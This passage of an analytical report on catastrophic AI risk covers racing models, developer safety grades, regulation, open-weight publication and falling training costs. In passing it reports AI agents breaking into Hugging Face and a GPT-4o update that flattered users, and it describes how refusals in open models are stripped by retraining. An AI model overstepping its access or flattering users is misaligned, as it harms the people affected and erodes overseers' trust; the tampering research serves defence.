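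When efforts add up or only the best counts, whoever gains most relative to their costs does all the work and the others rely on them. In a weakest-link problem, nobody can rely on anyone else, but nobody gains by doing more than the least willing participant, so everyone drops to that participant's level. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would leave the work to others least often in weakest-link games and most often in best-shot games, and their experiments confirmed this.

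When a system is only as reliable as its least careful participant, adding participants makes it less reliable only if they differ. Varian finds that identical participants make the same effort however many there are, but a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very costly. If each AI developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 41 per cent among five developers and 65 per cent among ten.

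AI safety has elements of all three. Finding an alignment method is close to a best-shot problem if the finder shares it, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that leading laboratories work together on safety research. Using the method properly is closer to a weakest-link problem, since one careless developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone. If an aligned system could protect the world from later misaligned ones, a careless developer would matter only if its misaligned system came first.

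In the example at the start of this section, the careless developer accounts for most of the total risk because its own risk is so much larger than the others'. The four careful developers still add a little, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem, in which the total would be 20 per cent whatever they did. If all five ran the same risk, none would deserve more attention than another. A careless developer adds to the danger only if its systems are capable enough for a critical attempt.

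### Why racing teams cut safety

So far each developer's level of care has been fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which competition makes developers less careful. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

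A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 5, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is five times as large as the advantage a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

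Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because either system would work with probability s. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of them, so the cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

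s = μ/(en)

and if this comes to more than 1, all teams choose complete safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and the winner causes a disaster 60 per cent of the time. Additional teams make recklessness cheaper. A team that expects to win one race in five pays for its own recklessness only one time in five.

If each team knows only its own ability, less able teams take more risks to make up for their disadvantage. If all the abilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes great risks when the race is close. The table applies the formulas to two settings.

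| What teams know | μ = 2, e = 1, two teams | μ = 2, e = 1, five teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5, two teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and so does more knowledge. The exception is in the middle row, where skill matters a lot and rivalry is mild. Only low-ability teams take risks there, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be one of them.

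This exception assumes that the losers never build anything. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's system, so in their model the number of teams changes the risk of a single attempt but not the number of attempts. If every team in that setting ran its own system at its chosen level of safety, the chance of at least one disaster would be 28 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, and the less able teams would be the most likely to cause one.

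### Whether one developer's restraint slows the others

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. States that learn each other's abilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find they are close. The paper finds that public knowledge of every state's ability is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win. One of its examples is the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead partly because the United States did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

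AI development may not be a race with a decisive winner. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that it has no finish line, because military AI keeps developing, and that the leader's knowledge soon leaks to its rivals. It also argues that little in the AI market would let the first company keep its position. If so, developers have less to gain from cutting corners, though the people running them may still believe they are in a race and act accordingly.

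*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In this model, two companies each spend 11 per cent of their computing power on this research, three spend 50 per cent, and four or five spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Making a lead half as decisive cuts the chance of catastrophe with three companies from 75 to 49 per cent.

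Gan chose the inputs so that three companies would produce a 75 per cent risk, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the risk levels are illustrative. The direction of the change is more informative, because Gan holds the total danger at any given speed constant as the number of companies changes, which means all of the increase in risk comes from companies racing harder.

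Economists disagree about what happens if one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry's resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. But according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them work, their model predicts that if one firm can credibly commit to slowing down, its rivals will do the same. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three follow the same rule. Rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the commercial prize for leading is less than three times what each company would be worth anyway.

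Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good on average. A catastrophe would hurt a firm as much if it stayed out of the race as if it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Mutual restraint is possible without a government, at least between two companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, the firms race forever. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer in a firm's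 interest even if the other firm races, and slowing down together is stable.

Restraint depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can then build a longer lead before its rival reacts. This is an obstacle in practice, since AI companies use unreleased systems internally. The model also has only two firms, and with more firms each would have more rivals to watch.

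### Competing to be safer

Competition can also encourage developers to be careful. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that rival developers have reasons to publish safety research that makes them look responsible and to look for faults in one another's systems. A single developer would have no competitor looking for its faults. Rivals might also build safer products if customers want safety and can tell which products have it.

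*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports part of this argument. Safety is hard to separate from quality in AI products, so fierce competition should lead companies to spend heavily on preventing many kinds of accident. A business will not keep paying for an agent that deletes its files, for example. But the paper also argues that frontier companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, because customers cannot see whether a model would behave well in a situation that has never arisen, and a company gains little from preventing an accident that would ruin its competitors too.

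This difference also determines which race models are relevant. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a careless team moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out only its own winnings. That fits a faulty product, but a critical attempt puts everyone at risk, so fear of failure restrains the careless developer less than it should.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave competition between developers or states a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Only dangerous capabilities had as high an average severity. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so most of these outcomes would fall far short of a permanent loss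 of control. With practical safeguards in place, the experts no longer put competition above 10 per cent, so they apparently regard it as one of the more manageable risks.

### How far developers differ today

The best-known comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control.

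These grades can't be converted into a risk per attempt, and they depend heavily on what companies publish. OpenAI tied for the top grade, and seven months later its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company with worse monitoring might have had a similar incident without noticing. The gap between grades may also matter less if the lower-graded companies' models are still too weak for a critical attempt, but only until those models catch up.

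Many companies also publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they would consider dangerous and the safeguards they would then adopt. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. DeepSeek had not published one by the end of that year. These frameworks are voluntary, and companies can rewrite their own.

Anthropic did so in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next level of capability. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version of its policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race with public information in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. In Gan's model, one company's pause would have achieved about a quarter of what a common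 rule could, so Anthropic may have given up a burdensome promise with a modest benefit. But in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing commitment makes rivals slow down, and a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome is not convincing.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as did Elon Musk, who leads xAI.

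### Minimum standards

A minimum standard directly targets the least careful developer. If a regulator could hold every developer in the first example to a risk of at most 5 per cent, the total would fall from 23.2 to 8.7 per cent, and the four careful developers would not have to change anything. A standard that bound those four but missed the fifth would achieve very little, since even halving their risks would lower the total by less than two percentage points.

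Varian shows that in a weakest-link problem, making participants pay for any failure, however careful they were, does not generally lead them to make the right effort. A better rule sets a level of due care and charges only those who fall below it. This also gives participants a common target, which they need because they could otherwise settle at any equal level of effort up to some limit. After an irreversible catastrophe, payment would come too late, so an authority would have to check the level of care beforehand.

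Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms might support regulation because shared rules relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. The duty to assess and reduce severe risks falls mainly on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A Chinese company that offers such a model for download in Europe has to comply. The Act does not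 cover developers that stay off the European market, models that a company uses only for its own research, or military systems. A secret government project could therefore make a critical attempt without breaking these rules.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The full duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the European threshold. A well-funded start-up with little revenue escapes most of them, as does a company that reaches dangerous capabilities with less computing power. Each company also writes its own framework, so a careless developer can write a lax one and still comply. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on large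 companies, and Illinois has passed a law too. None of the three states can do much about a foreign developer with no business there, or about the federal government's own projects.

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It has no revenue threshold, but it applies only to those six companies. According to Gan, each is to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, and the companies do not have to publish the audit results. It includes Meta and xAI, two of the companies with low grades, but leaves out Amazon, every Chinese developer and any company that enters the field later.

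Gan points out that the accord also leaves each company free to choose its speed. If all three companies in the model raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. They would use part of the extra safety to race faster, raising research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, the risk would be about 4 per cent. The model cannot measure how well auditors would find faults, and finding faults is the accord's main purpose. But if Gan is right about companies' incentives, a minimum standard that covered only safety work would lose part of its benefit even if every developer met it.

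## Publishing model weights

Minimum standards and outside auditors can influence a model only while its developer controls it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, whatever the developer later agrees to do. A new developer has to spend a great deal of money before it can make a critical attempt, but publication gives thousands of people a finished system to run and alter.

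### What the developer gives up

A company that sells access to a model runs every copy itself. It can see how customers use the model, ban those who abuse it and replace the model when somebody finds a fault. In April 2025, for example, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI could stop offering that model but could not remove the copies other people already have.

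The developer also cannot see what people do with the model, so it cannot trace abuse to a particular user and may never learn that any happened. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it, and those who benefit from the flaw will keep the old one. The developer can no longer rely on separate filters that check requests and answers, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

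Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo this with further training. A small amount is often enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. They also report that safeguards can weaken by accident when a company adapts a model to its own work using harmless data.

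One expert team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, so most users don't need the skill to do this themselves. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers to run and even more hardware to retrain, which somewhat limits who can use or alter them. Tse and colleagues therefore think that at the frontier this risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

Nobody knows how many people use a published model. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face, and thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same files many times, while a single copy can serve a whole organisation. The count of altered models is probably too low, because people who make a dangerous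 version for their own use have no reason to share it.

### When publication adds critical attempts

Publishing a model's weights adds critical attempts only if the model, or something people can cheaply build from it, could cause an irreversible catastrophe. On the evidence so far, no download of gpt-oss-120b counts as a critical attempt. But a developer has to judge the most dangerous version that someone else could make, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe as published may be able to cause one after further training or with better tools.

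If a published model is dangerous enough, anyone who has it can start a new attempt, either by retraining it or by giving it control of something its developer would never have let it control.

These attempts are not independent, because every variant inherits most of its weights from the same base model. Suppose a published model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would lead to catastrophe in any variant, and each variant adds an independent 0.1 per cent risk from its own changes. The cumulative risk is 5.1 per cent with one variant, 14 per cent with a hundred and 65 per cent with a thousand. With a hundred independent attempts at 5.1 per cent each, the cumulative risk would be above 99 per cent.

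Publishing a model's weights also removes the protection of stopping every copy after the first warning. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, that protection kept the risk below 5 per cent. If a hundred users each ran a copy that made one such attempt at catastrophe, and catching one did not stop the others, the risk would be 63 per cent. In practice, a public warning would persuade some users to switch their copies off, so the risk would be between these two figures.

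Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely than selling access does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the lack of evidence is unsurprising because no current model could cause a full loss of control. Their position is reasonable for today's models but gives little guidance about a model that could make a critical attempt.

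### How far open models lag behind

The most capable models are closed, and open-weight models reach the same level some months later. Epoch AI measures this delay with an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better, meaning that the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of cases when the test results are repeatedly resampled. From January to late May 2026 the average delay was four months, or six months if the open model's actual score has to be higher.

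UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models only on hacking. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

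| Source | What it measures | Models or period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

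The figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of four months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because leading companies do not always release their best models. UK AISI may have slightly overstated the delay, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

An open model only months behind the closed ones can still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had seen, and the institute does not claim that open models will match them as quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary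 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, though The Decoder notes that it outperformed GLM-5.2.

The delay gives defenders time to prepare. A bank with access to the best closed model can use it to find and repair weak points before attackers can run a similar model without safeguards. But repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

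The delay matters for the cumulative risk because, while it lasts, only a few companies could make a new kind of critical attempt. If one of their systems revealed a dangerous flaw without causing a catastrophe, they would have perhaps half a year to understand it and warn everyone else before a similar model was available to download. That is not long, given that OpenAI took about eight weeks just to go from first seeing its agents' message board to discovering that they had attacked Hugging Face. Cheaper training or a theft of weights could shorten the period.

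### Experiments on altered models

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. Further training cut the model's refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. OpenAI then trained one version to be good at biology and another at hacking.

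They compared the biology version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. A High model in biology could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above an open-weight model from DeepSeek. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

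Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges. Its score on harder ones rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. They attribute this to weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which specialised training did little to improve. They concluded that publication would add little to the risk from existing open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High capability.

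OpenAI was judging its own product, but it tested what an attacker could turn the model into, which is more informative than testing the released version. Some of the study's weaknesses, such as small training sets and simple tools, make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The researchers also did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look worse. The larger problem is that the result is out of date. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. That 11-point difference is greater than the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

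Other researchers have tried to build models that attackers cannot easily make dangerous. The most promising method is to keep dangerous information out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. In the stricter version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the training documents. In the other version, a small model checked some of the flagged documents and put the safe ones back. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

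The filtered models scored at chance level on the harder of two tests of the removed knowledge, and their other abilities did not decline. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But they had only 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models. They could also use dangerous information supplied with the question, and no defence the researchers tested held up against an attacker who both supplied the information and retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the information is easy to look up, the attacker gains little from the model.

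OpenAI had also cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and found that this made little difference to the model's ability in biology. Casper and colleagues think that results may depend on the details of the filtering. They also conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general tendencies, such as a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. This suggests that filtering would help more against misuse than against misalignment. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) hypothesizes that filtering could also reduce misalignment, for example by removing stories in which AI systems turn against people.

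Safeguards that developers add after pre-training have done worse. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Current defences of this type largely failed. Post-training appeared to make one family of models easier to tamper with and another harder, so publishers had no simple rule to follow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to build safeguards into the model itself, but says the methods are still at an early stage.

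Some publishers have not even reached that stage. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the leading closed models in ability but far behind in safety. UK AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

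### The case for publishing

Defenders of publication argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do. If a criminal can get the same help from an existing open model, a new one of equal ability makes little difference. The argument works well for a single release, and OpenAI relied on it for gpt-oss. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new release were 5 per cent more capable than the best existing open model, the fifteenth would be about twice as capable as the starting model, though no single step looked dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute risk too.

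A related argument is that closed models are vulnerable too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers removed safeguards by retraining both an open model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through a service that let customers adapt it, and restricting publication would leave that route open. However, the owner of a closed model can inspect the customer's training data, ban the customer or end the service, and the customer never receives the weights. The comparison gives closed developers a reason to guard such services better, but it is weaker evidence that publication is safe.

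Outside research is a stronger argument for publishing weights. Some work on how models function requires direct access to the weights, and UK AISI uses open models for some of its research. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. A better alignment method from such research could lower the per-attempt risk for every developer. Tse and colleagues think that giving only approved researchers access would preserve many of these benefits, but it would also let a developer choose its own critics. Below the capability level where critical attempts become possible, the research case for publishing seems good. Above that level, researchers could still learn much from weaker open models without anyone publishing the dangerous one.

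Publishing weights can also make society more resilient. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patients' data on its premises, and nobody else can switch the model off or change it without notice. Security teams can adapt a model to their own systems instead of depending on a few suppliers. Tse and colleagues accept that this lowers the risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers gain access to them. They also note that many products may be built on a few open base models, so that one flaw spreads to all of them, including the hospital's copy, and no single company can repair it.

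Defenders' last main argument is that open weights let smaller companies and poorer countries use and adapt advanced AI, which makes it harder for a few firms or governments to control it. This supports Carlsmith's wish for a world too strong for any single system to overpower. A good open model a few months behind the leader might help contain a misaligned model. But if attack is much easier than defence, as Scher believes, each person who can run an open model this capable adds more danger than protection. The benefit is also limited because few people can afford to run the largest models. Anyone who thinks that concentrated power is the greater danger, and that defence can keep up, has good reason to favour publishing weights for much longer than Scher would.

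### What publishers and governments do now

American companies mostly publish the weights of their smaller models and sell access to their best ones. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss but sells access to its GPT flagships, and Google does the same with Gemma and Gemini. Meta became known for its open Llama models but has offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only as a service. Anthropic publishes no weights. In China, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their leading models, while Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but keeps some of the strongest private. All these decisions are subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which an action that any one of several actors can take alone happens more often than it should, because only one of them has to misjudge it as worthwhile.

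Publishers increasingly release models in stages. Z.ai first let approved security partners test GLM-5.3, then sold access to it, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI sorts models into three zones. Under the framework, publishers release green models freely, release yellow ones in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of red ones. They judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and the danger threshold is lower for open models than for closed ones. If a model turns out to be red after release, the publisher can only rely on others, such as websites that host copies, to limit the damage. The framework is voluntary, and Tse and colleagues say nobody had previously set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

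Governments have done little specifically about published weights. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. China's standards body, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities disclose risks and define prohibited uses more clearly. The White House accord of September 2026 does not cover Chinese companies, which publish the most capable open models. The European Union's AI Act can cover them, but an order to withdraw a published model would stop only downloads from the company and leave existing copies in use.

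## Falling costs and the number of capable actors

Dangerous capabilities would spread even if no developer published its weights, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Researchers call this spread diffusion. The number of organisations that can match the best model is small and may be shrinking, while the number that can build a model of some fixed standard, such as the best model of 2026, grows as costs fall. Similarly, only one runner at a time holds the world record for the mile, but more than a thousand people have now run it in under four minutes, which nobody had done before 1954.

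If irreversible harm becomes possible at a fixed level of ability, an organisation far behind the leaders can still make a critical attempt. But if only the strongest system in the world could overpower everyone else, the number of leaders matters more.

### Why leaders can stay ahead as training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how the cost of training AI is connected to the number of capable actors. In the paper, compute efficiency means how well a model performs for the money its developer spends on computing for training. It improves when chips do more calculations per dollar and when better methods need fewer calculations. Training a program to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in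 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost.

Greater efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also lets every actor, including the richest, get a better model for the same budget (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described both effects for training data.

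If a large AI company, a medium-sized company and a university group keep their budgets constant while efficiency improves, the large company will be the first to train a model that can, for example, break into well-defended computers. The medium-sized company will be able to afford such a model later, and the university group later still, but by then the large company will have far more capable models. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors. Those companies could warn others and build defences before a capability spreads, but only if they test their models well enough to notice it.

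The largest investors have raised their budgets much faster than anyone else. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3. Leading companies also keep their best methods secret, and some design their own chips, so improvements do not reach everyone equally.

A leading developer's advantage shrinks when further improvement stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by building a more accurate one. If a capability that could be used to cause a catastrophe has a similar limit, other developers will catch up with the leaders in that capability. Defenders would then have no better models than attackers, and safety would depend on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

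Some dangerous models may also be cheap to train from the start. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

### How fast costs are falling

The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The cost of training them has grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, and chips have delivered 49 per cent more computing per dollar each year since 2023. Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability are much less certain.

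Many estimates suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply it halves every six to eight months, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive of about fourfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into one scale of ability and estimated a sixfold yearly cut. To see how much ability extra computing adds, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where each generation used the same training methods. They then credited the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. The comparison used only twelve models, and the estimate was 4-fold with one generation and 20-fold with another. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

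Anson Ho's later review of the research for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the main estimates. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute also presents this analysis on its website. The analysis tracks the least computing anyone had used to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

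| Source | What it measures | Yearly cut in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate cited in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier of ability | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Cheapest model to match an earlier one | 16-fold or 60-fold |

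The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The catch-up figure measures how quickly a follower can match an existing capability, so it is the most relevant to how many actors can reach a fixed level. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. Estimates for the frontier exclude most of these advantages, and many also exclude post-training, where much recent progress has happened.

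Changes in data quality also make it hard to measure how much better methods reduce the computing needed for training. If better methods really cut it tenfold a year, they would have made training a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from cleaner and better-chosen training data, some of it written by other models.

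The catch-up figure is also very sensitive to individual models. xAI used an enormous amount of computing to train Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released a model of similar ability that had taken far less, though nobody had invented a much better method in that week. Across levels of ability, the estimated yearly cut in computing ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and newer models may score well partly because developers train them for the tests. Still, a critic who called the method unreliable forecast a 13-fold cut for the year to September 2026, while the analysis forecast 20-fold. The yearly cut for followers is probably more than 3-fold and less than 60-fold.

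Small developers may gain less than large ones from better training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains to a few changes that help far more in large training runs, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. In runs of 10^16 calculations, tiny by current standards, better methods might have cut the computing needed only 20-fold over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for large models. If this pattern continues, each further cut will get harder as the computing needed for a capability falls toward the size of small runs. But Ho points out that the study ran experiments only up to 10^18 calculations and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

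### From $100 million to $1 million

The disagreement over how fast costs fall shifts the timeline by years. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and only better methods reduce the cost. If the cost falls threefold each year, it is $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, and $1 million after 4.2. The number of years until the cost reaches $1 million is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year. The last column assumes that a leader who spends $100 million today multiplies its spending by 3.5 each year.

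| Yearly cut from better methods | Time until it costs $1 million | Same, if chips also improve 49% a year | Leader's spending when better methods alone have cut the cost to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | $19 billion |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | $2.5 billion |
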